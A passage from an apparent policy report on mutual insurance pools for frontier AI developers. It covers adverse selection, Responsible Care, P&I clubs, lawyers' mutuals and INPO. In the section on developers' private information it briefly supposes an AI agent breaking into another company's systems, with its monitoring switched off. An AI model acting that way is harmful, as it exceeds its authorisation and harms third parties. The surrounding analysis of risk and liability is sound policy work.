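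The pool survives only narrowly. If the firms would pay only 10% extra, Firm 3 would pay at most $33 million and would leave too. Firm 4 would then be alone, paying $40 million a year to cover its own losses. Firm 3 would also leave if the firms would still pay 20% extra but the pool added 5% to its price for running costs, because its bill would be $36.75 million, above its $36 million limit. Firm 2 would stay only if the firms would pay 50% extra, and Firm 1 only if they would pay 150% extra.

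The table compares this outcome with two alternatives, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Expected loss | Most it would pay | Voluntary, one price | Voluntary, priced by risk | Compulsory, one price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 10 | 12 | stays out | 10 | 25 |
| Firm 2 | 20 | 24 | stays out | 20 | 25 |
| Firm 3 | 30 | 36 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| Firm 4 | 40 | 48 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

If the pool could measure each firm's risk and charge accordingly, all four firms would join and none would subsidise another. Firm 1 would gain $2 million a year and Firm 2 $4 million. They forgo these gains when the pool unravels.

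If the law made all four firms join at one price, they would all have cover, but Firm 1 would pay $15 million a year more than its expected loss and Firm 2 would pay $5 million more, to the benefit of Firms 3 and 4. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that a mandate for AI developers would eliminate adverse selection and keep premiums down. In this example, a mandate lowers the price from $35 million to $25 million, but only the two riskier firms were paying $35 million. Massachusetts made a similar trade in 1973, when it required health insurers to cover mental health care in their general policies. Its legislature had concluded that people unlikely to need this care weren't buying cover for it, which raised the price for people who were likely to need it.

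A single price also gives firms less reason to become safer. If Firm 4 halved its expected loss to $20 million, the average for all four would fall from $25 million to $20 million. Firm 4 would save $5 million a year, and the other three would share the remaining $15 million. With risk-based prices, or with no insurance, Firm 4 would save the whole $20 million.

### Offering a choice of contracts

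A pool can learn about firms without inspecting them by offering more than one contract and seeing which one each firm picks. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed how to do this with a deductible.

Suppose Firm 1 has a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion accident and Firm 4 has a 4% chance, which gives them the expected losses above. An insurer offers two policies. Full cover costs $40 million a year, the fair price for Firm 4. The other policy has a deductible of $800 million, so it pays $200 million after an accident. It costs $2 million a year, the fair price for Firm 1.

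Firm 1 takes the cheap policy because full cover would cost four times its expected loss. The cheap policy would also benefit Firm 4, paying it an average of $8 million a year for a $2 million premium. If Firm 4 still values cover at 20% more than the expected payout, the cheap policy is worth $9.6 million to it, a gain of $7.6 million. But full cover is worth $48 million to it and costs $40 million, a gain of $8 million. Firm 4 therefore takes full cover, and the insurer can tell the two firms apart by the policies they choose.

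The safe firm, Firm 1, would like much more than $200 million of cover at a fair price, but under this arrangement the insurer can't sell it more than that. If the cheap policy paid $250 million and cost $2.5 million, Firm 4 would switch to it, and the insurer would lose an average of $7.5 million a year on Firm 4.

Under some conditions the market may never settle. Siegelman describes a market in which a fair premium is 20 for 99% of customers and 60 for the other 1%, so everyone could have full cover for 20.4. The safe customers would rather pay the extra 2% than accept a large deductible. But a rival insurer can tempt them away with a slightly cheaper policy designed to put off the risky ones, so the shared price cannot last.

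Breakaway groups would be less of a threat to a mutual of six developers, because two firms on their own can't spread much risk. Even if their accidents were unrelated, each firm in a pair would face 71% of the standard deviation in losses that it would face alone, compared with 41% in a pool of six. A safe developer that leaves is more likely to insure itself than to join a rival pool.

Mutuals have another way to sort their members, which the economists Bruce Smith and Michael Stutzer described in 1990. A mutual can pass part of the losses from an industry-wide bad year on to its members, and safer firms mind this less. Suppose a mutual normally pays claims in full but pays only half in a bad year, which comes one year in five. For simplicity, assume that each firm's chance of an accident is the same every year. On $1 billion of cover, the reduced payment costs Firm 1 an average of $1 million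 a year and Firm 4 an average of $4 million, because Firm 4 is four times as likely to have a claim. If the mutual is $2 million a year cheaper than a policy that always pays in full, Firm 1 prefers the mutual and Firm 4 prefers the policy.

Retrospective premiums don't sort firms in this way if every member owes the same amount, because a member's bill doesn't depend on how likely it is to claim. Suppose five developers like Firm 1 and one like Firm 4 agree to split all losses equally. Each would expect to pay $15 million a year. That is a bargain for the risky developer, but the other five are willing to pay at most $12 million each, so they would leave. Such a mutual would have to assess a firm's risk before admitting it, as some older pools do by inspecting applicants.

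### Do developers know their own risk?

Adverse selection requires a firm to predict its losses better than the pool can. Siegelman points out that private information helps a firm do this only if it knows which parts matter and how much weight to give them. Even then, the advantage is small if accidents are mostly luck.

Most of the evidence on how well people know their own risk concerns individuals rather than firms, and it is mixed. In a survey by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 46.3% of American drivers placed themselves among the safest 20%. John Cawley and Tomas Philipson found only a weak relationship between retirees' predictions of whether they would reach 75 or 85 and whether they did. A later study by Michael Hurd, James Smith and Julie Zissimopoulos found that such predictions were more informative. People who died between two rounds of their survey had given themselves a 45% chance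 of reaching 75, on average, while those who survived had given themselves 65%.

Frontier developers have information that an insurer lacks. A developer knows if an agent's monitoring was off for a week, how much testing the company skipped before a launch, and what its safety staff are complaining about. This probably helps it predict moderately bad accidents, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. It helps much less with catastrophes, because no developer has had one and nobody knows how much skipped testing would cause one. A developer may be able to tell that it is riskier than it was last year without knowing whether its expected loss from a catastrophe is $10 million a year or $400 million.

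If insurers and developers know equally little about the risks, the safer developers have no reason to think they are overcharged, and the pool doesn't unravel. But insurers and developers may well be ignorant in different ways. Trout suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because they pushed ahead where others held back. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize's value. Trout offers no data for this suggestion, and such data would be hard to collect. In his 2025 article, he also expects overconfidence in a young industry with so many venture-backed startups.

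The pool would still fail if its riskiest firm were overconfident. Suppose Firm 4 wrongly believes its expected loss is $15 million instead of $40 million. It would pay at most $18 million, so it leaves along with Firms 1 and 2 at the opening price of $25 million. Only Firm 3 remains, and Firm 4, the firm most likely to have an accident, has no cover.

Insurers face a winner's curse too. When several compete for a customer, the one that offers the lowest price may have underestimated the risk. Trout thinks this is probably why insurers charge extra when they are uncertain. They are very uncertain about AI, and in the example adding just 5% to the price was enough to lose Firm 3.

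### When careful firms want insurance most

The four firms all dislike risk equally, since each would pay 20% extra. In reality, someone unusually cautious may both take more precautions and buy more insurance. Economists call this advantageous selection, or sometimes propitious selection, a term Siegelman credits to David Hemenway.

Suppose Firms 1 and 2 are so cautious that each would pay up to $26 million, and Firm 3 would still pay $36 million. Firm 4's managers like to gamble, and would pay only $24 million to insure against an expected loss of $40 million. At the opening price of $25 million, only Firm 4 leaves. The average expected loss of the other three is $20 million, so the price falls and no other firm has a reason to leave.

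A judgment-proof firm can behave like Firm 4 without enjoying gambling. It also values cover at less than the damage it might do, because its victims would bear part of the loss. If the developers with the fewest assets were also the most careless, a voluntary pool might be safer than the industry as a whole, but it would leave out the firms whose victims most needed compensation.

Advantageous selection, in which more careful firms buy more insurance, is plausible among frontier developers. A company that employs many safety researchers may also have directors who worry about a catastrophe, and it would have less to fear from an insurer's inspection. But how much insurance a developer wants probably depends more on how much cash it has, and a company as rich as Anthropic has less use for cover however careful it is.

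### What happened in real insurance markets

The usual test for adverse selection compares customers who faced the same prices. If those who chose more cover later made more claims, they may have known something that the insurer didn't, or having more cover may have made them careless. If they made fewer claims, selection was probably advantageous.

Siegelman reviewed the published evidence on three questions. The first was whether customers can predict their losses better than their insurers can, and whether the worst risks buy more cover as a result. The second was whether "death spirals", in which rising prices drive out one group of customers after another, are a serious problem in practice. The third was whether insurers typically limit how much cover safe customers can buy, as the theory of deductibles predicts. His answer to all three was largely no, although he accepts that some cases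 of adverse selection are well documented. He thinks advantageous selection is at least as plausible in many markets.

His review is more than 20 years old and draws mostly on people insuring their cars, health and lives. Adverse selection might be stronger among companies, because they can hire analysts to study their own risks, which few drivers do.

The legal disputes he describes help show when customers leave. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a Los Angeles employer couldn't make women contribute more than men towards the same monthly pension. Women live longer on average, so the ruling made pensions a worse deal for men. The economist George Benston later warned that men would give up annuities and the market would suffer, but the market seems to have survived. The Court had pointed out that an employee could leave the plan only by leaving his job, and few people would do that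 over one slightly overpriced benefit.

In Rhode Island in the 1980s, customers could leave their insurer more easily, and Blue Cross & Blue Shield feared that younger and healthier people would move to rival health plans that offered more preventive care. It therefore charged employers its lowest rate if they offered only its traditional cover, and its highest rate if they offered a competitor's plan but not Blue Cross's own imitation of such a plan. When the competitor sued, neither side disputed that healthier people would tend to switch.

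A frontier developer with plenty of cash is more like the Rhode Island customers than the Los Angeles employees, because it can insure itself at almost no extra cost. A flat-priced pool would keep its safest members more easily if leaving also meant losing something they wanted, such as legal protection or access to large customers.

### Responsible Care

Voluntary codes of conduct offer some evidence about companies. The best-studied is Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, set up in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much a firm had to reduce its pollution. One of the association's board members described the approach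 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms assessed their own progress, and the association expelled none of them.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined which firms took part and whether they improved. The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

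Firms were more likely to be members if their plants were dirtier than expected or if they operated in the dirtier parts of the industry. Members also tended to be larger, more specialised in chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised it or its brands.

Members didn't clean up any faster than other firms, and may have been slower. Across firms, membership was associated with slightly less improvement each year, by about a ninth of a standard deviation. The effect was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked at how individual firms changed after joining or leaving. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2.

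Membership was worth more to firms with high emissions because they were more likely to need a defence after an accident or in a lawsuit. A member could then say that it had followed the industry's accepted practices. King and Lenox compare this protection to insurance. Since nobody checked whether members followed the practices, a firm could have the protection without doing much to follow them.

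The evidence has some weaknesses. The association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, and many of those counted in 1990 had presumably joined the association for other reasons, such as lobbying. But firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, which suggests that the earlier members don't fully explain the pattern. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. The study also ignores the programme's other aims. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash describes interviews at 16 member firms, all of which said they now demanded much more of their distributors.

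Although dirtier firms were more likely to be members, Responsible Care didn't unravel. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid association with dirty ones, or that dirty companies were rushing to join. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) offers an explanation. Dow and DuPont were so large and so closely identified with chemicals that they stood to gain a lot from improving the industry's reputation, even if others shirked. Firms with little chemical production could stay out and still get some of the benefit.

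Lenox also summarises a 2003 study in which he and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Firms that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, and the less successful ones had none. Lenox and Nash suspect that expulsion made the difference, but four programmes are too few to establish that, since they differed in many other ways.

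The National Association of Chemical Distributors shows how expelling firms that refuse outside checks might sort members, since a firm with a well-run warehouse has less reason to refuse. According to Nash, in 1994 the association began requiring members to send their environmental policies to an outside body for checking, and in 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to take part. After it voted in 1998 to require on-site audits, it expelled nine more for refusing them. Refusing a check is easier to detect than failing one, and harder to argue about.

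The distributors' association was strict partly because its members' business depended on it. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check on their distributors, and the manufacturers were much stricter with the companies they dealt with than with one another. Distributors were tired of being audited separately by each manufacturer, and a distributor that refused the common audit risked losing suppliers.

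Responsible Care later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report according to which the research played a direct role in the programme's reform.

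### What to expect from frontier developers

If a pool of frontier developers charged every member the same without checking how safe each one was, the safest would probably stay out, or leave when the price went up. This assumes that they know they are safer and can afford to cover their own losses. The richest developers clearly can afford to. It is doubtful that developers know how their risk of catastrophe compares with that of other members, but they are more likely to know this about smaller accidents, so adverse selection should be worse in a pool that also covers those.

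The prediction would be wrong if the developers with the best results from independent safety audits joined first, bought the most cover and stayed after a price rise. Researchers would have to interpret this pattern carefully because there are so few firms. A careful developer might stay out because it is rich, so the fairest comparison would be between developers with similar amounts of cash.

A reporting scheme could instead attract careful firms and put off careless ones, because the main burden of membership is disclosing incidents, and careless firms have more to disclose. Suppose membership is worth $5 million a year in goodwill, and each incident a firm reports costs it $1 million in legal risk and embarrassment. A developer with two incidents a year would gain $3 million by joining, while one with 20 would lose $15 million and so would stay out.

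This works only if members have to report everything. If nobody checks, the careless developer can join, report two of its 20 incidents and gain the same $3 million. It may well gain more than the careful one, because it needs the goodwill more and has more to learn from other firms' mistakes. An unchecked scheme would then resemble Responsible Care in its early years, when some of the worst firms were among the most eager to join.

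An insurance pool could require members to open their incident records to inspection. This would deter careless developers more than careful ones, offsetting some of the advantage that careless developers get from a single price. It would also deter careful developers worried about their trade secrets, so the pool would do better to ask for incident records than for details of how members train their models.

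To find out which kind of firm a scheme has attracted, it would be better to look at incidents revealed by other sources, such as victims or former employees, than to count reports, because an honest member files more reports than a secretive one. If members of an unchecked scheme had already reported nearly all of these incidents, the comparison with Responsible Care would be too pessimistic. If a scheme with audits and expulsions mostly attracted developers that had been hiding incidents before they joined, checking doesn't deter careless firms in the way the example assumes.

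## How shipowners and law firms choose and watch the members of their pools

Some large American law firms have stayed for decades in a pool that charges careful and careless firms the same price, even though they could buy insurance for less elsewhere. In theory, such a pool should lose its careful members. Shipowners have insured one another since 1855. Both groups consist of competitors, and both choose their members carefully.

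### The shipowners' clubs

Protection and indemnity clubs, or P&I clubs, are mutuals that cover shipowners' liabilities to others, such as injured crew and the owners of lost cargo. Separate policies cover damage to the ship. According to Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (2026), a British law of 1854 exposed shipowners to large new liabilities. Marine insurers didn't want to cover them, because a single accident could be ruinously expensive and they had little data for setting a price. Owners formed the first club in 1855. The 12 clubs in the International Group cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Underwriting results from P&I Clubs expected to stay underwater* (2026).

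A shipowner applies to one of the clubs, which may first send a surveyor to inspect the ship, especially if it is old. The ship must stay "in class", meaning that an independent inspection body has certified its hull and machinery. Members have to train their crews and follow environmental rules, and Afroze notes that a club can charge more or refuse cover if they don't. They tell the club's managers about their ships and past claims, but don't have to show their records to rival owners.

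Premiums, known as "calls", depend on a ship's size, type and claims record. They are typically higher for older ships, according to the broker Lockton's *P&I renewals*. If a year's claims are higher than expected, a club can retrospectively charge its members a supplementary call.

A member that leaves its club remains liable for supplementary calls on the years it was insured, unless it pays a release call. West P&I, one of the 12 clubs, set its release call at 7.5% of the year's premium for 2024/25 and 15% for each of the next two years. An owner that paid $1 million a year would owe $375,000 to end its obligations for those three years.

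The clubs also insure one another. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) sets out who pays for each part of a very large claim.

| Part of the claim | Who pays in 2026/27 |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All 12 clubs together |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Outside reinsurers, under a separate contract |
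| Above $3.35 billion | The clubs again, which can charge their members |

For a $500 million accident, the owner's club would pay $10 million, the clubs as a group $90 million, and the reinsurance programme $400 million. The clubs keep some of the reinsured risk through Hydra, an insurance company in Bermuda that they own jointly. The International Group of P&I Clubs explains that this lets the clubs keep premiums they would otherwise pay to outsiders. Hydra holds each club's money in a separate compartment, so it can't be used to pay another club's debts.

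In March 2024, a container ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people and causing a very large loss for the system. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26* reports that reinsurance premiums rose for every type of ship at the next renewal. A year later, the Group charged more to owners of the type of ship with the worse record. Gard's table shows the rate for container ships rising by another 15% for 2026/27, while the rates for most other types fell. The owner of a container ship of 100,000 gross tons (a measure of its volume) now pays about $102,000 a year for the ship's share of the reinsurance, about $13,000 more than before.

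Members notice the cost of other people's accidents. London P&I's claims and expenses came to 108% of premiums in 2025/26, partly because of its share of other clubs' claims, though investment income still left it with a surplus (London P&I, 2026). But members can't always see what they are paying for. Lockton, a broker, complains in *Market Trends* that the Group has become less willing to tell members and brokers the number and size of shared claims.

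### The tanker owners' agreements

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil. The British and French governments spent millions on the clean-up and struggled to make the owner pay. They had to prove the owner was at fault, and the law let owners limit their liability according to the size of the ship. Insurance helped little because a liability policy pays only what the owner legally owes.

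In 1969 seven oil companies responded with TOVALOP, the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution. Any tanker owner could join by showing that it had enough insurance or money. Members promised to pay governments' clean-up costs unless they could prove they weren't at fault. The limit was $100 per ton of the ship's size or $10 million, whichever was less.

Under TOVALOP, each shipowner was responsible for its own spills and bought its own insurance, much of it from the P&I clubs, so members didn't share their losses directly. CRISTAL, which followed in 1971, was closer to a risk pool. Its members, oil companies that owned the cargoes, contributed to a common fund in proportion to the oil they handled. The fund added to what the shipowner paid, at first up to a combined total of $30 million per spill. Both agreements dealt mainly with paying for spills, and neither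 relied on members inspecting one another's ships.

Owners joined TOVALOP partly to head off stricter national laws and partly because the oil companies that hired their tankers commonly required it. CRISTAL paid only if the tanker belonged to TOVALOP, so a cargo owner that hired any other tanker lost CRISTAL's extra protection. TOVALOP soon covered the great majority of the world's tanker tonnage.

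In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany, and the damage far exceeded the agreements' limits. French victims spent years suing the Amoco oil company in an American court. The industry later raised the limits to as much as $70 million under TOVALOP and $135 million for TOVALOP and CRISTAL combined.

Governments had meanwhile negotiated treaties that served the same purpose by law. One made tanker owners liable without proof of fault and required them to carry insurance. Another set up a fund financed by companies that receive oil. CRISTAL was always supposed to be temporary, and its full name begins "Contract Regarding an Interim Supplement". In February 1997, with stronger versions of the treaties in force, the industry ended both agreements. Keeping them would have given governments less reason to join the treaties.

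Insurance requirements make membership of the P&I clubs less voluntary, because a ship without the right papers can't trade normally. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have a certificate proving that it is insured against pollution claims. Later treaties require similar proof for fuel spills, passengers and wrecks, and the European Union requires most large ships that enter its ports to have liability insurance.

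But the treaties require insurance but not club membership, and they accept other insurers or even a bank guarantee. A shipowner can choose among 12 clubs or buy a policy elsewhere, though it would struggle to find cover in the billions outside the clubs. So while insurance is often compulsory, the need for large cover induces the owners of most large ships to join a club. The clubs were more than a century old when the first of these treaties took effect, so the law didn't create them, though it probably helps to explain why so few owners stay outside.

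### Law firms that inspect their rivals

Large American law firms could usually buy malpractice insurance, but they couldn't rely on it. Insurers pulled back in the mid-1970s, and those that remained priced big firms together with solo lawyers and accountants. Groups of firms therefore set up their own mutual insurers. *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (Baker and Swedloff, 2017) is a study of these mutuals based on interviews with 53 lawyers, brokers and insurance staff. The interviewees weren't a random sample, but the mutuals are so secretive that there is little other evidence.

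The largest lawyers' mutual is the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS). It began in 1979 with 35 firms and $1 million in capital, according to ALAS's *Our Story*. By October 2026 it had 224 firms, including 95 of the 200 highest-earning American firms, with about 85,000 lawyers in total, according to ALAS's *Key Attributes of Our Mutual Company* (2026). Baker and Swedloff roughly estimated that lawyers' mutuals together covered about 40% of lawyers at firms with more than 50 lawyers.

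ALAS generally admits only firms with at least 35 lawyers, and looks at how they are managed, their past claims and what they do to prevent mistakes. It then charges every member the same price per lawyer for a given deductible and limit. In the earlier example of adverse selection, charging every firm the same price led two of the four to leave. A senior executive at a commercial insurer told Baker and Swedloff that firms with spotless records could pay 30% to 35% less elsewhere. Yet ALAS says that between 98% and 100% of its members have renewed in each of the past 22 years.

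Careful selection is part of the explanation, because if all the members are fairly good risks, the best of them don't lose much by paying the average. But a firm that could save 30% is still giving up a significant amount of money, and members gave Baker and Swedloff several reasons for doing so.

The most common reason for joining ALAS was that it would still insure firms in a crisis. In the mid-1980s, total liability premiums in the United States more than doubled in two years, and some firms couldn't buy the cover they wanted. The mutuals kept insuring their members. Unlike a commercial insurer, a lawyers' mutual can't move its capital to a more profitable business.

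Changing insurers is also risky. Malpractice policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. If a firm switches, the old insurer may reject a claim as too late, and the new one may reject it on the grounds that the firm already knew about the problem. Members also enjoyed each other's company, and one general counsel outside ALAS said, half joking, that it was "for the studly firms". Members liked having lawyers from similar firms handle claims, too.

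Three smaller mutuals formed mainly because ALAS at first excluded New York firms and discouraged Californian ones. They adjust their prices somewhat for each firm's claims. MPC, based in San Francisco, had nine members at the time of the study. Its auditors visited each firm every year and reportedly stopped lawyers in the corridor to ask whether they had read the manual. Across the mutuals, members shared details of their finances, management, growth plans and possible claims.

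Some of the pressure is social. A lawyer whose firm has had an expensive year may have to sit through a meeting where its claims are shown to rivals. One interviewee knew of firms that had gone back to their partners determined not to be the "poster child" next time. An insurance executive thought MPC's members could ask questions that no firm would answer for an outside insurer, because there were only about ten of them and they all belonged to the same club.

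It is harder to say whether this prevents mistakes. Another commercial executive claimed that ALAS's loss record was no better or worse than the rest of the market's. He was a competitor, but if he was right, ALAS did no better than the market even though it chooses firms partly for their good records. Baker and Swedloff's interviews can't settle the question, since they offer stronger evidence on why firms stay than on whether staying makes them safer.

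Like the shipping clubs, the law firms don't carry their largest losses alone. When Baker and Swedloff wrote, ALAS bought reinsurance for losses above $5 million. The New York mutual, BAR, took only a minority share of its members' cover and arranged three-year policies with commercial insurers for the rest. When the head of AIG, one of those insurers, tried to raise prices sharply, the three-year terms let the firms keep their existing policies at the old price, and they then replaced AIG.

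In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman cites these mutuals in support of shared residual liability, the proposal to make frontier developers help pay for one another's catastrophes. The mutuals give some reason to think rivals can share sensitive information. But the law firms chose whom to pool with, and ALAS could turn away a firm it didn't trust, whereas a developer would have to share liability with even its most careless rival. Friedman would partly offset this by charging each company according to its riskiness, which he suggests estimating from its computing power and AI revenue.

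### Legal forms open to American firms

Firms that want to insure one another in the United States don't need to found a conventional insurance company. They have three main alternatives:

- A risk retention group is a liability insurer owned by the firms it covers, under a federal law of 1981 that Congress broadened in 1986. Once one state has licensed it, it can operate in the others without a full licence in each. Its members must face similar liabilities, and it can't cover workers' compensation or damage to members' own property.
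- A group captive is an insurance company owned by several firms, often based in Vermont or Bermuda. Regulators supervise it more lightly than an ordinary insurer, and it can cover a wider range of risks than a risk retention group.
- A risk purchasing group bears no losses itself. Its members use their combined size to negotiate with a commercial insurer.

Three of the four lawyers' mutuals were group captives and the other was a risk retention group. MPC also had a commercial insurer issue the policies, and it reinsured the whole first layer of cover. This let members show clients a policy from a well-known insurer while the mutual carried the risk.

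Frontier developers could probably use any of these forms. If they chose a risk retention group, the law would forbid it to exclude a firm solely to give its members a competitive advantage, so a group of leading developers would need safety reasons for rejecting a smaller rival. State guaranty funds, which pay some claims when an insurer fails, wouldn't cover the group's policies, so neither its members nor their victims could turn to those funds if one huge accident used up the group's money.

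A mutual can also be temporary. In the mid-1980s about 15 law firms set up a captive called PLUG to provide one layer of cover that they couldn't buy. It stopped issuing policies once commercial insurers offered that layer again on acceptable terms.

### Would the shipping model work for AI?

Afroze proposes mutual pools for AI systems that act with little supervision, with separate pools for finance, hiring and healthcare. Members would include both companies that supply the systems and companies that use them. They would pay more if their systems affected more people and less if they had better safety practices. Membership might be voluntary at first but would become compulsory above a certain size, such as 10,000 AI-assisted employment decisions a year. A sector's pool would pay the first $50 million of a loss, all the sector pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would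 cover the rest.

The argument for pooling insurance among AI companies rests on similarities with shipping in the 1850s. AI companies face new liabilities, wary insurers and limited data, as shipowners did then. Both run complicated systems that they only partly control, and an accident can do enormous harm to outsiders. Afroze also expects a pool to fund inspections and testing that small companies couldn't afford alone.

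Frontier developers would be only a small part of these pools, if they joined at all. A separate pool for the few companies that train the leading models would face different problems. Shipowners and law firms had four main advantages, which the two kinds of AI pool share to different degrees.

Afroze's pools would have many members, as the P&I clubs do, but ships mostly have accidents one at a time. If a thousand employers use the same hiring model, a fault in it could make all of them liable in the same month, and adding more employers that use it wouldn't help. Sharing losses among the sectors would help little if the hospital's and the bank's systems ran on the same underlying model.

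Frontier developers are too few to spread the losses from a catastrophe widely. A small pool could still work, since MPC managed with nine members and nuclear operators also have a mutual. It may even be better at peer review. However, MPC could buy cover for its largest losses from commercial insurers, and developers can't rely on being able to do the same.

Both older kinds of pool also handle many moderate losses. *Renewal 2026/2027*, a notice from one of the P&I clubs, reports that the number of claims was stable in 2025, though the total cost of claims of up to $3 million was the highest since 2020. A pool's staff learn from such claims which members are careless, and get practice before something serious happens. Afroze's pools would probably have enough moderate claims to do the same. One company whose software screened tenants agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a discrimination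 case, about the size of an ordinary shipping claim.

A developers' pool that covered only catastrophes might go ten years without a claim. Its members could learn very little about one another from that, since careless and careful developers alike would have no claims. They could learn more if the pool also covered smaller accidents, or reviewed near misses as if they were claims.

Practices are also easier to inspect in shipping and law than in AI. A surveyor can test a lifeboat, and a visiting lawyer can check whether a firm has a system for spotting conflicts of interest. Insurers know from long experience which faults tend to lead to claims. Inspectors could check some of the practices on Afroze's list, such as whether a person reviews important decisions. But a hiring system may change after an inspection, so the pool would have to inspect it again after major updates.

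Inspectors at a frontier developer could confirm that it had tested a model before release and kept its monitoring switched on, but they couldn't say with much confidence how far this reduced the chance of a catastrophe. They might also see information useful to a competitor. A law firm reveals little by showing a rival its diary system, but a developer's safety tests can reveal what its next model will do. Independent inspectors would help protect this information, as they do in shipping, though members would then lose some of the frankness that MPC gained from direct contact.

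Finally, expulsion has to hurt a member's business. A shipowner without acceptable cover can't trade normally, and a tanker outside TOVALOP could lose its customers. The evidence that expulsion would hurt law firms is weaker. The departures that Baker and Swedloff describe came from mergers, collapses and moves to another mutual, and a firm with a good record could leave and buy cheaper insurance the next day. ALAS seems to rely more on choosing the right members than on threatening to expel them.

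Afroze would let a pool suspend the cover of a member that fell below the pool's standards. In a compulsory scheme, this would leave the member's victims unprotected unless the law also stopped the member from operating. Suspending a hospital's AI system might be reasonable, but a pool would be reluctant to shut down a supplier that thousands of other members used. The oil-pollution treaty partly protects victims by letting them claim directly from the insurer, and most disputes between the insurer and the shipowner don't affect their claims. For a frontier developer rich enough to insure itself, losing cover would hurt only if customers or the law required the developer to have it.

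The proposal also differs from the shipping clubs in ways unrelated to the technology. Victims of an AI accident would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then try to recover the money from any negligent member. P&I clubs traditionally reimburse an owner for what it legally owes. Paying without proof of fault would be quicker and kinder to victims, but it would bring the pool more claims, so the clubs' record is a poor guide to the cost.

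Afroze argues that shared ownership gives members a reason to be careful, because everyone pays when one of them has an accident. But in a pool of 200 equal members, each bears only 0.5% of its own loss, so the clubs, like any other insurer, need deductibles, surveys and higher prices for members with bad records.

Frontier developers might learn more from MPC than from the P&I clubs. They could start by insuring one another for ordinary claims, visiting one another's offices every year, and buying outside cover for anything larger. They would then find out, before much money was at stake, whether they could tolerate being inspected by rivals. But most of the cost of a catastrophe would remain uninsured until reinsurers were willing to cover it.

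## Joining to protect an industry's reputation: nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public held all the companies that ran American nuclear plants responsible for one company's accident, so they could not avoid sharing the consequences, as a law firm can by refusing to pool with a careless rival. By December the industry had set up its own inspectorate, and every operator in the country belonged to it.

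### Why a firm might pay for its rivals' safety

When the public and regulators judge an industry by its worst member, a precaution at one firm protects all the others. Suppose ten firms would each lose $2 billion in business if any one of them had a disaster. A precaution costs a firm $5 million a year and lowers its annual chance of causing a disaster by 1 in 1,000. A firm that buys it alone saves an average of $2 million a year, so it isn't worth buying. If all ten firms buy it, each saves $20 million a year and ends up $15 million better off. But a firm that leaves the precaution to the other nine saves $18 million and spends nothing. An agreement among the ten will hold only if breaking it costs a firm more than the $3 million a year it would gain.

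Cooperation is easier when there are few firms, partly because they can watch one another and partly because each has more to lose. If one company owned five of the ten firms, taking the precaution at any one of them would save it $10 million across all five, so it would pay the $5 million without any agreement. The threat to the industry also has to be believable. If regulators would never shut anyone down and a disaster cost each firm only $200 million, universal precautions would cost each firm $5 million a year and save it only $2 million, so no firm would want the agreement.

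Accidents also have to be visible, or the public has nothing to judge. The motive disappears if customers can easily tell firms apart, because they can then leave a firm that has a disaster for its competitors. Even where the motive is real, it may not be enough to make firms improve. Chemical companies created Responsible Care to repair a shared reputation, but while the programme had no outside checks or expulsions, its members cleaned up no faster than other firms.

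### The founding of INPO

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island said that the nuclear industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's official report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes how INPO works, because the Commission wanted to know whether oil companies could copy it.

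Officials quoted in Joseph Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) said that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards, utilities took a close interest in one another's affairs. Their shared reputation gave them a reason to hide the industry's failings as well as to fix them. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to stop, and they abruptly settled.

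Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since it was founded, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Full membership was easier to achieve because there were so few companies. By about 2010, 26 utilities ran all 104 of the country's reactors.

### Inspections and grades

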